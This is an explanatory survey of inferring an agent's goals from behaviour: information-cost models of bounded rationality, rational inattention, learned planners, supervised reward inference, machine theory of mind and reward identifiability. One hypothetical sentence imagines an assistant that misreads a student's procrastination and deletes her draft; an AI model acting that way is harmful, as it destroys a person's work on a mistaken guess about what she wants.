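An agent may know where both prizes are, search far enough ahead and discount later rewards sensibly, and still go left out of habit. Working out that the right-hand path is better takes more effort than following the habit. Information-theoretic bounded rationality is a family of models that include a penalty for this effort. The penalty grows as the agent's policy moves away from a default policy, which gives the probability of each action before the agent has thought about the current choice.

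### The price of leaving a default

Let π₀(a) be the default probability of action a and U(a) its utility, which at the fork is the discounted value of a path. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The first term is the expected utility. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀, which is zero when the policies are the same and positive otherwise. A large β makes the penalty for departing from the default small.

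Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the logarithmic cost from three assumptions. The cost of settling on an outcome depends only on how probable it was, less probable outcomes cost more, and the costs of narrowing the possibilities in stages add up to the cost of doing it at once. Only positive multiples of −log p meet all three. The physical analogy is a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to push it into a fraction p of the space is also proportional to −log p.

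To solve the problem, let Z be the sum of π₀(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions, and define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives βU(a) = log(π*(a) / π₀(a)) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / π*(a))

The first part does not depend on the agent's policy π. The second subtracts the divergence of π from π*, which is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Under π*, each action's probability is proportional to its default probability times exp(β × utility).

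Suppose the agent's default is to go left with probability 0.8, A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and β is 5. Always going right earns 1.06 with an information cost of 0.32, for a net reward of 0.74. Keeping to the default earns 0.86 and has no information cost. The best policy goes left 53% of the time and has a net reward of 0.89.

At β = 0 the agent follows its default. Boltzmann rationality is the special case in which the default gives every action the same probability, because π₀ then cancels out of the formula. A default can also fix the Boltzmann rule's problem with duplicates. Ten of Pitis's eleven replies are paraphrases. If the default gives those ten a combined probability of one half, the agent's probability of choosing one of them is also one half, because all eleven replies are equally good.

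### Several choices in a row

For an agent that will face more choices later, the value of a state becomes

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π₀(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a))

with Q defined from V as before. This is the soft Bellman equation with the default probabilities as weights. Ortega and Braun also let β differ from one decision to the next, so that an agent can think harder at some forks than at others. They apply the same formula to events outside the agent's control, where a negative β describes an agent that expects bad luck. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, treat whole sequences of decisions and actions as codes and measure their complexity by information.

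The weights matter when some routes involve more decisions than others. Suppose the right-hand path runs through a maze with five junctions, the default at each junction is an even chance of either turn, and a wrong turn leads nowhere. With β at 5, each correct turn has an information cost of about 0.14. Calculated backward from the prize, the value of going right is 0.56 instead of 1.06, so the probability of a left turn at the fork rises from 0.22 to 0.78. The ordinary soft Bellman equation includes no cost for the junctions and still gives 0.22. An information cost can therefore explain why someone who would walk straight to B gives up on B when a maze is in the way.

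This kind of planning can also hide the agent's goal from an observer who assumes that it is optimal. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, imagine a captain whose favourite port lies beyond dangerous waters. The captain knows that mental strain makes mistakes likely, and so heads for the second-best port by a route that leaves room for error. An optimal captain with the same reward would sail straight to the favourite port, so standard inverse reinforcement learning rules out the true reward, however many voyages the observer records. In their model, the agent is penalised for the gap between its overall pattern of visited states and actions and a default pattern. The usual Bellman equations then no longer hold, and Çelikok and colleagues show that inferring the reward becomes equivalent to inferring the payoffs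 of a game.

### When the agent also chooses its default

In rational inattention, a theory from economics, the agent does not know what its options are worth and incurs a cost to learn about them. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, showed that its choices follow a generalised Boltzmann rule that depends on both the true payoffs and the agent's prior beliefs. The rule has the same form as the formula above, with 1/β as the cost of a unit of information. The default, which so far has come from outside the model, is now the agent's own average behaviour, meaning how often it takes each action across all the situations it thinks possible. The agent chooses these frequencies to maximise its utility minus the cost of information.

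Suppose B is present on half of the agent's visits, and checking whether it is there takes effort. With A worth 1, B worth 2 and β at 5, the best plan is to go right on 62% of visits when B is there and on fewer than 1% when it is not. This implies a default probability of 0.31 for going right. If B is present on fewer than about 28% of visits, the best plan is never to check and always to go left. In *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) point out that most standard choice models give every option a positive probability, whereas this one can give an option zero probability. They add that choices in such cases carry very little information about the agent's payoffs, beliefs and costs.

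### Habit and preference can trade places

Inverse reinforcement learning can use the formula as its model of the agent, in place of the Boltzmann rule. At the fork, the log-odds of a left turn are

log(π₀(left) / π₀(right)) + β × (U(left) − U(right))

The observer sees only the total. If the default probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the first term is log 4, or 1.39, so A remains the likelier choice until B's utility exceeds A's by 1.39/β. At β = 5 the required gap is 0.28, which B reaches when it is worth 2.05 times as much as A. Without this habit of choosing A, the agent would be equally likely to choose either option when B was worth 1.52 times as much as A.

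The observer can explain the agent that goes left 53% of the time by a default probability of 0.8 for going left, with B worth twice as much as A. An even default with B worth 1.48 times as much as A fits exactly as well, and so does a default of 0.99 with B worth 3.2 times as much. A strong habit also explains the systematic error that the Boltzmann rule could not. With a default of 0.99 and B worth twice as much as A, the agent goes left on all ten visits about 70% of the time.

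Any utility U′ can reproduce an observed policy π if the default is proportional to π(a) exp(−βU′(a)). If the default is unrestricted, the behaviour therefore rules out no reward. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with the default in place of the planner.

In *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025), the default can represent biases towards particular actions, heuristics, averages of past decisions, or actions that have worked well before. Actions that have worked well before partly reflect what the agent wants, so treating the whole default as error would discard some evidence about its goal.

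### Changes that separate them

An observer can separate habit from preference by moving the prizes, if the habit stays the same. Suppose the agent goes left, toward A, 53% of the time when A is 2 steps away and B is 6. It goes left 76% of the time when B moves to 8 steps, and 34% when B stays at 6 and A moves to 4. Each move changes one path's utility by a known factor, so the observer can work out from the changes in the log-odds that βA is 5 and βB is 10, which makes B worth twice as much as A. The habit accounts for the rest of the log-odds, 1.39. The observer needs to know γ for this, but not β.

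Swapping the prizes is less useful. It shows up a habit of going left, but a habit of taking A moves with the prize.

Another option is to change how much effort the agent can spend, for example by giving it more or less time. The table shows how often two agents go left, assuming that changing the time limit affects only β. Both go left 53% of the time at β = 5.

| β | Habit of 0.8, B worth 2 A | No habit, B worth 1.48 A |
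|---|---|---|
| 1 (hurried) | 76% | 51% |
| 5 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 (plenty of time) | 24% | 56% |

The observer does not need the exact values of β. If more time to think makes the agent go right more often, the right-hand path has the higher utility.

Both tests can fail if the default changes. Ortega and Braun note that a new set of options might change an agent's default and its β. Under rational inattention the default does change, because the agent adjusts it to the environment and to the cost of information. But the theory predicts how it changes, so the observer can check that prediction.

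Reaction times may offer further evidence. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the divergence from a default to how long a decision takes.

If departures from a default do take longer, quick left turns and slow right turns would point to a habit of going left.

Economists have worked out more exactly what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour under different rewards. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out a test for an observer who knows the true state of the world and how often the agent takes each action in it. The agent must face at least two environments with different rewards but the same prior beliefs and the same cost of information, because with only one environment any information cost passes the test. The agent's behaviour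 fits rational inattention if it could not gain by swapping one action for another, given the beliefs its choices reveal, and could not gain by paying attention in one environment as it did in another. The test leaves a set of possible rewards and costs that explain the data equally well.

Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more from people's choices. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows that variation in payoffs and in the cost of information can together determine both preferences and that cost. The people in the model must know how payoffs are distributed before they look into any one option. Kristensen and Zhu drop that requirement and find that enough variation still determines the systematic parts of payoffs and costs, as well as the prior, unless people also differ in ways the observer cannot see. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention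 to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a single parameter to the classic model and shows that the arrival of a new product provides more than enough evidence to determine it.

Wang applied the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The estimated cost of information was close to zero when a posting specified both what the work was and how much of it there was. At the estimated costs, workers took a task 2.62% of the time on average. The model predicts that this rate would rise to 8.90% if the costs were halved and 12.87% if workers knew everything, though nobody has observed workers under either condition. On these estimates, an observer who assumed workers were fully informed would mistake much of their reluctance for dislike of the work.

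Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, address the same confound in AI assistants that suggest changes to a person's work. A programmer may reject a large rewrite because it is bad or because it is too much to check. In their model, the person's default leans further towards rejection as the change gets larger, and the assistant infers both the person's goal and the cost of checking. They can separate the goal from the cost because they assume the form of the penalty on larger changes and a short list of possible goals. They also prove that the suggestion most informative about the cost of checking is always one the person will probably reject.

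In simulations where checking was costly, an assistant that planned two suggestions ahead reached the person's goal 51.5% of the time, against 21.5% for the best assistant that planned only one. An assistant that knew the person's goal and costs reached it 99% of the time. When checking was cheaper, planning two suggestions ahead did not improve the success rate. The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, so the simulations do not test how well the model fits real people.

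### Inverse decision modelling

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) fix what an agent ought to want and ask how its behaviour falls short, whereas the usual question is what the agent wants.

Jarrett and colleagues' general scheme starts with a planner that turns a set of parameters into behaviour. The parameters can include the reward, the discount factor, beliefs about the world and the costs of processing information. The investigator sets some of them, called normative, and an inference procedure fits the rest, called descriptive, to the observed behaviour. Running the planner with the fitted values gives the closest match to the agent that this kind of planner can produce. If the reward is the only descriptive parameter, the scheme reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They present the result as a description of how an agent appears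 to behave, and make no claim about its internal decision process.

Their example planner has three information costs. The first is the cost of deciding, measured by how far its policy diverges from a default, as in Ortega and Braun's model. The second is the cost of departing from its prior model of how the world works. When this cost is low, the planner is optimistic, because it leans towards models under which things turn out well. The third is the cost of forming beliefs, which measures how surprising each update is. When this cost is high, the planner adapts slowly to evidence.

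The method was tested on a simulated doctor who repeatedly decides whether to test a patient again or declare a diagnosis. A test costs 1 and is right 70% of the time, a correct diagnosis earns 10, and a wrong one loses 36. An optimistic doctor and a doctor who adapts poorly both tend to declare the patient ill after two positive tests, whereas a neutral and adaptive doctor would wait for three. The method told the first two doctors apart. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which attributes all behavior to the reward, underestimated how much both doctors cared about wrong diagnoses. It estimated the ratio of the loss to the gain as 2.7 for one and 2.6 for the other, but the true ratio was 3.6.

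Jarrett and colleagues then studied records of 1,737 patients from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors chose every six months whether to order a brain scan. The estimated cost of departing from the prior model was 3.86 for all patients, but 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. A higher cost means less optimism, so the doctors appeared more cautious with these groups, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

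The direction of this result is more informative than its size. Optimism depends on the reciprocal of the cost, so the three groups are all close to neutral and the differences between them mean little. The conclusion also depends on the chosen reward, which subtracts 1 for a scan and adds 2.5 when the doctor becomes more than 90% sure. Doctors who value certainty more for older patients might produce similar records. Both experiments used an even default, so they did not test whether the method can separate habit from preference. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how far data can determine the parameters in general.

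### Is an information cost a search cost?

The divergence measures how far a policy moves from its default, which may differ from the work needed to find the right action. Suppose one of a thousand combinations opens a safe and the default policy picks each with equal probability. The information cost of choosing the right one is log(1,000)/β whether the combination is written on the door or takes a week to calculate. Similarly, signposts at the maze's junctions would make it easier to navigate but would not change the cost, unless the agent's default were to follow signs.

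Ortega and Braun interpret the cost as one of searching, which *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) calls "the resource cost of finding the action". In a later paper, they consider an agent that draws options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when its resources run out. They prove that its choices approach the exponential rule as the number of draws grows, with β corresponding to that number. But with many draws both rules almost always pick the best option, so we can infer little from this result about agents that make mistakes. They leave the connection between the search cost and the time and memory that algorithms use to future work.

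One reply is resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths. It keeps the idea that an agent makes good use of limited resources, but penalizes the computation itself. The researcher specifies which algorithms the agent could run and the penalty for each step, then asks which algorithm best balances utility and effort. On this view, the divergence is a convenient stand-in that researchers should replace when they know the algorithm. Jacob and colleagues' search budgets are one such replacement.

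The choice between them changes what an observer can infer. Suppose the agent at the fork draws three options from its default, which gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, and takes the best of those. It goes right 49% of the time whenever the right-hand path is better, even if B is worth a hundred times as much as A. An agent that pays an information cost responds to the size of the difference. With the same default and β at 5, it goes right 23% of the time when B is worth 1.6 A and more than 99% of the time when B is worth 4 A. An observer can therefore tell which kind of agent is at the fork by raising the value of B and checking whether right turns become more common.

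## Learning the bias together with the reward

Raising the value of B can show which of two models fits the agent at the fork, but only if the observer has thought of both. The agent's mistake may be one that nobody has modelled. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, an error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

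Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by learning the planner from data along with the reward. They still needed assumptions, because any reward can fit any policy when the planner is unrestricted. Their experiments tested how few assumptions would be enough.

### What the observer assumes

Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans the same way on many maps, each with its own rewards. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. People also improve with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors treat their behaviour as fixed over time.

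Assuming that the agent uses the same planner on every map does not rule out an agent that minimises its reward. One of the two algorithms therefore also assumes that the agent is close to optimal, and the other also assumes that the observer knows the rewards on some of the maps.

### A planner that gradient descent can adjust

Both algorithms represent the planner as a value iteration network, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016. Value iteration, a standard planning method, sets every state's value to zero and then applies the Bellman equations repeatedly, so that each pass carries value one step further from its source. The value of A reaches the fork after two passes, and the value of B after six.

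On a grid, a square's new value depends only on the squares around it. A neural network can therefore carry out each pass by applying a convolution, which uses the same small set of weights around every square, and then taking the maximum over actions. Shah and colleagues used ten passes.

Training sets the weights, so the network can represent bad planning as well as good. For example, if the weights shrink values too much on each pass, the agent undervalues B, and if they set the chance of slipping too low, it walks too close to danger.

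If the rewards are known, gradient descent can adjust the weights until the network's policy matches the agent's. If the weights are fixed, it can adjust the rewards instead.

The known-rewards algorithm first trains the planner on maps with known rewards, then freezes it and infers the rewards on the remaining maps. Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method is similar, but it learns only the person's beliefs about the dynamics and keeps the Boltzmann rule.

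The optimal-start algorithm works without known rewards. It first simulates an optimal agent on random maps and trains the planner to imitate it. It then uses that planner to make an initial estimate of the real agent's rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together. The search is meant to end at a planner near the optimal one, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

Suppose that on other maps the agent also passes up distant prizes known to be worth 2 A. The known-rewards algorithm can then learn a planner that undervalues distant prizes, so the left turns at the fork no longer imply that B is worth little. The optimal-start algorithm can detect only errors that no reward would explain. An optimal planner and a B worth less than 1.52 A already explain the left turns, so those turns don't lead the algorithm to change the planner.

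### The gridworld test

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. A move sometimes slipped sideways. The simulated agents were an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic planner, an overconfident one that overestimated the chance of the likeliest outcome, and an underconfident one that underestimated it. Each had a noise-free version and one with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve agents.

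Each algorithm received 8,000 of an agent's policies. The known-rewards algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent and then froze it, which amounts to assuming a particular planner. They also tried an exact planner that assumes optimality.

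They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the achievable true reward the resulting policy earned. The table gives averages over the agents. Its last column shows how often each method predicted the agent's action on new maps with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents | All agents | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
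| Known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Optimal start, then joint training | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Boltzmann planner assumed | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Optimal planner assumed | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Joint training without the optimal start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
| Exact planner, optimality assumed | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

On average, both algorithms did better than the same network with an assumed planner. But the optimal-start algorithm beat the assumption of optimality only on the noisy agents, where it did about as well as the Boltzmann assumption. It seems to have learned mainly whether an agent was noisy.

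The clearest evidence that a program can learn a systematic bias comes from the known-rewards algorithm. It earned 98.5% and 98.8% on the noisy naive and sophisticated discounters, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. But on the noise-free overconfident agent it earned 82.1%, less than the 87.5% from assuming optimality.

Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality does so well without noise because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and going there and staying earns nearly all the available reward. A high score can therefore hide errors in the other inferred rewards.

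Using the network also reduced performance. On the optimal agent, the exact planner earned 98.1%, the known-rewards algorithm 86.9% and the optimal-start algorithm 88.5%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That holds for the noise-free agents, where the exact planner beat both algorithms in all six cases. On the agent that was optimal except for Boltzmann noise, the exact planner earned 8.7% and the two algorithms each earned about 91%. The comparison does not include an exact planner that allows for noise, which might have beaten all three.

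### Good predictions from a useless reward

Joint training without the optimal start earned almost none of the achievable reward, yet it predicted actions better than any other method for every one of the twelve agents. The exact planner shows the opposite pattern. It earned 98.1% of the reward on the optimal agent but predicted only 25.7% of that agent's actions, when guessing among the five possible actions would get 20%. (Several actions are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy.)

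Without the optimal start, the planner and the reward adapted to each other, and together they reproduced the agent's behaviour. The reward earned 2.6% for all twelve agents, so it probably had little to do with what any of them wanted. It doesn't look like the negative of the true reward either, because planning for that would lead to the worst squares and a score far below zero. This method made the most accurate predictions, so an observer choosing on that basis would have picked it.

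The impossibility theorem allows such failures, and here ordinary training produced one. The methods that worked relied on the optimal start or on the known rewards. Shah said on the podcast AXRP in 2020 that the version with known rewards was "unrealistic in practice", though it gives a good intuition for the approach. All the agents were simulated, and researchers had already described most of their biases.

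### Going straight from behaviour to reward

If the observer has tasks with known rewards, learning a planner may be unnecessary. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. Each training task has some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network compresses the behaviour into a short summary, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.

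Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the agent's possible rewards, weighted by their probability given its behaviour. This average is enough for choosing a policy, because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects them. Its average value over the possible rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward.

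The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data. The helper's advice to an agent that went left at the fork depends on which agents were in that data. Suppose that, among training agents that went left, 70% valued B half as much as A and 30% valued it twice as much. The network then learns to estimate B's value as 0.95 times A's, and a helper with γ = 0.9 sends every such agent left. If 90% had valued B twice as much as A, the estimate would be 1.85 times A's value and the helper would send them right.

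With such data, the behaviour doesn't have to resemble good planning at all. Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or move an object to one. In one set of recordings, the arm only gestured towards the object's target without picking the object up. A policy trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

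In another set, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, so a method that assumed good planning would have inferred the wrong place. The new method still brought the arm 93% of the way to its target, compared with 96% with the true reward. Known rewards therefore help even when an agent systematically does the opposite of what it should. They would not help if the arm moved the same way whatever its goal, because its behaviour would then give no information about the goal.

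This approach needs many labels, though. Reaching 93% took 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the figure fell to 50%, and on the harder task of moving an object it fell from 78% to 2%. Where the labels did not cover the states that a policy might visit, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy pursued those rewards.

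Schwarzer and colleagues also reran Shah and colleagues' gridworld test with 30 trials. A version of their method that takes a whole policy as input came close to the maximum for all twelve agents and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm on each. They conjecture that it did better because it never has to approximate the agent's planner. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the value iteration network rather than from a lack of information in the data. But the labels came from simulators that already contained the true reward. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to get such labels from people, perhaps through occasional ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions.

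### Learning what agents are like from a population

A program can also learn about agents from many examples of their behaviour, without reward labels. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) train a network, the ToMnet, to predict what unfamiliar agents will do. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. One part of the ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third predicts the next actions from both summaries. By training on many agents, the network learns which kinds of behaviour are common.

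One ToMnet experiment resembles the fork example. The agents lived on grids with four objects, and most would walk some distance for a favourite. For the other 20%, the penalty for each step was so high that they generally took the nearest object. When an agent passed up near objects for a distant one, the ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere on the map. When an agent took the nearest object, the ToMnet predicted that it would probably take a near object again. A left turn at the fork is ambiguous in the same way as taking the nearest object, and the network's interpretation depends on how common short-distance agents were in its training.

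The ToMnet does not output a reward. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted its summaries of the agents, agents with the same favourite object were close together. The researchers could interpret these groups because they had assigned each agent its favourite.

The ToMnet also revealed a pattern that the researchers had not known about. Some of the agents were neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, that could see their surroundings but had no memory. The ToMnet's summaries of these agents fell into two groups, one for agents that explored by following walls clockwise and the other for agents that followed them anticlockwise.

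Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the ToMnet on agents with false beliefs, by sometimes swapping objects while an agent could not see them. The ToMnet, which saw the whole map, predicted that the agent would keep acting as though nothing had moved. Such predictions may reflect a pattern learned from the training data. A replication study of a later variant, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), mostly attributes the variant's success to this, since about 10% of its training examples involved false beliefs. The explanation fits the original ToMnet less well, because it made similar predictions even when trained without swaps.

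To get explicit predictions of the agents' beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to output their beliefs about each object's location, and trained the ToMnet to predict those outputs. The researchers doubt that this will scale, because real agents rarely supply such labels and an observer cannot predict beliefs about everything.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) build this kind of supervision into the network. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network estimates the preferences from past journeys. It estimates the beliefs by comparing those journeys with recent ones, because a pedestrian who has stopped visiting a favourite place may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination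 from only these two estimates and the journey so far.

With half of the current journey visible, the network predicted the correct destination out of 24 in 36.3% of cases, and a Bayesian model with built-in knowledge of how the pedestrians move did so in 34.8%. With the whole journey visible, the network was correct in 55.6% of cases and the Bayesian model in 93.1%.

Beliefs were much harder to recover than preferences. The network scored 0.33 at identifying places that pedestrians wrongly believed were closed, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a model that always predicts correct beliefs scores 0. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. Editing the estimated preferences to favour a different kind of place raised the probability of such places by 15 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers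 made the edit. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed reduced its probability by only about 2 points.

Doering and colleagues make "no claim of unsupervised identifiability". The simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs during training and kept preferences fixed, so a change in recent behaviour could count as evidence about beliefs. If preferences could change, an agent at the fork that used to go right and now goes left might think that B has gone or might have lost interest in B. For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest looking for routes that change only after someone announces a disruption.

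### Choosing which mental states to include

All these networks have a fixed structure, whereas *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to select which mental states an explanation needs. It answers questions about written stories, and some about videos that it first converts to text. A language model extracts what happened, proposes a small set of mental variables and possible values for each, and estimates how likely each action would be given those values. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

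It then scores the explanation as

− (entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty, so the score is higher for confident answers from simple models. If the score is below a threshold, the program tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another agent's mind, and keeps the addition that raises the score most. If no addition helps, it looks further back in the story.

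In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya has observed and what she believes, and it gives each answer a probability of one half. Its score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The program then adds her goal and her action to the model, since someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not start arranging roses she thought were damaged.

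AutoToM averaged 80.9% across five sets of test questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63.4% on its own. AutoToM averaged 82.7% with models that the researchers specified by hand, so choosing the variables automatically lowered the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM still sometimes misses relevant variables or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

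AutoToM has neither known rewards nor labels from a simulator. Its assumptions about people come from the language model's estimates of how they usually behave and from the cognitive models that supply its list of variables. These assumptions suit stories whose authors expect readers to reach a particular answer.

They would be less reliable at the fork. After ten left turns, a model that includes only the agent's goal would probably infer with high confidence that the agent prefers A. Its score would pass the threshold, and the program would stop before accounting for whether the agent believes B is there. The program's list of variables does not include short search or steep discounting, so these could affect the answer only through the language model's estimate of how likely a left turn is.

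## What extra knowledge makes the goal recoverable

Counting unknowns shows how much an observer must know besides an agent's behaviour to recover its goal. In a world with three states and two actions, the agent's policy has three free numbers, one probability for each state. The reward has six, one for each state-action pair. The dynamics have twelve, two for each pair, because the probabilities of the three possible next states sum to 1. Including the discount factor, there are 19 unknowns, and the policy gives three numbers.

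The count does not include the planner. If the planner is also unconstrained, any reward is consistent with any policy. Even if the observer knows that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with soft values, and knows β, γ and the dynamics, the policy provides only three numbers for determining six unknown rewards.

### What a Boltzmann policy reveals

Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of two actions are

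log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

The policy therefore shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what this leaves open. The rule implies that (1/β) log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

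R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For any choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. In the three-state world this leaves three free numbers, the difference between six rewards and three probabilities. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward (1/β) log π(a | s), which fits the policy perfectly and describes an agent that cares only about its next action.

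Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves.

Earlier sections avoided this ambiguity at the fork by assuming that only the prizes carry reward. Without that assumption, an agent that values A at 1 and B at 2 behaves exactly like one that also gets a reward of −0.9 for turning right and 1 for the next step. Since γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9 at the fork and cancels the first.

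If a shortcut skips the first square of the right-hand path, B is five steps away. Going right is then worth 1.18 to the first agent, which still prefers it to going left for 0.81. The second agent still receives the 0.9 penalty for going right but never reaches the square where it would receive the offsetting reward. Going right is worth only 0.28 to it, so it goes left. The agents now choose differently because the penalty and offsetting reward are attached to actions, and the shortcut changed where an action leads. If the penalty applied to landing on the first square, the shortcut would avoid both the penalty and the offsetting reward, and the agents would still agree.

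### Which ambiguities matter for which use

An ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this test to check which kinds of data are enough for which uses of a reward. They let the reward depend on the state the agent reaches, which creates another ambiguity besides shaping. The observer can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, and the reward still fits the data as long as the average stays the same.

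If a helper only wants the best policy in the environment where the observer watched the agent, neither ambiguity matters, because the helper can compute that policy from any reward that fits.

Rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can have very different averages in another. Suppose the last step towards B is slippery, and the agent reaches B half the time and a ditch half the time. A reward of 2 for B and 0 for the ditch averages 1, and so does a reward of −98 for B and 100 for the ditch, so both give the same behaviour. If gravel raises the chance of reaching B to 0.6, the averages become 1.2 and −18.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose outcome probabilities change, however slightly, and any number we choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour has that number as the action's new average.

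The same problem affects agents with false beliefs, even if the environment never changes. Such an agent plans with its believed dynamics T̂, so we can't tell apart, from its behaviour, reward functions whose differences cancel under T̂. A helper plans with the true dynamics T, under which those differences may not cancel. Knowing exactly what the agent believes is therefore not always enough to help it. Skalse and Abate found the same kind of problem when the agent and helper discount future rewards differently.

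Some predictions are the same whichever fitting reward the observer picks. Suppose somebody charges a toll of 0.3 for the left-hand path and changes nothing else. Two rewards that differed by shaping before the toll still differ by the same shaping after it, so they predict the same new behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and by Lars van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that identifies such predictions, but they stress that other predictions depend heavily on the choice of reward.

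### Ways to supply what is missing

The table lists assumptions that restore identification. In the first four rows the observer also knows β and γ.

| Assumed planner | Extra knowledge | What unlimited data then determine |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The dynamics | The reward, up to shaping |
| Boltzmann | The dynamics, and the reward of one action in each state | The whole reward |
| Boltzmann | The dynamics of two sufficiently different environments | The reward, up to an added constant |
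| Boltzmann | The dynamics, a deadline, and the fact that rewards stay the same over time | The reward, up to an added constant, if the environment is varied enough |
| Optimal | Dynamics that the observer can set at will | The reward of each state, up to scale and an added constant |
| Boltzmann, with a given horizon | The reward, and a formula for beliefs with few unknowns | The agent's beliefs |
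| A rater who scores what they think happened | How the rater's beliefs depend on what they see | The rater's score for every possible journey, if the beliefs are varied enough |

The observer can use knowledge of beliefs in place of knowledge of rewards, or two environments in place of one, but every row in the table still assumes something about how the agent gets from its goal to its actions.

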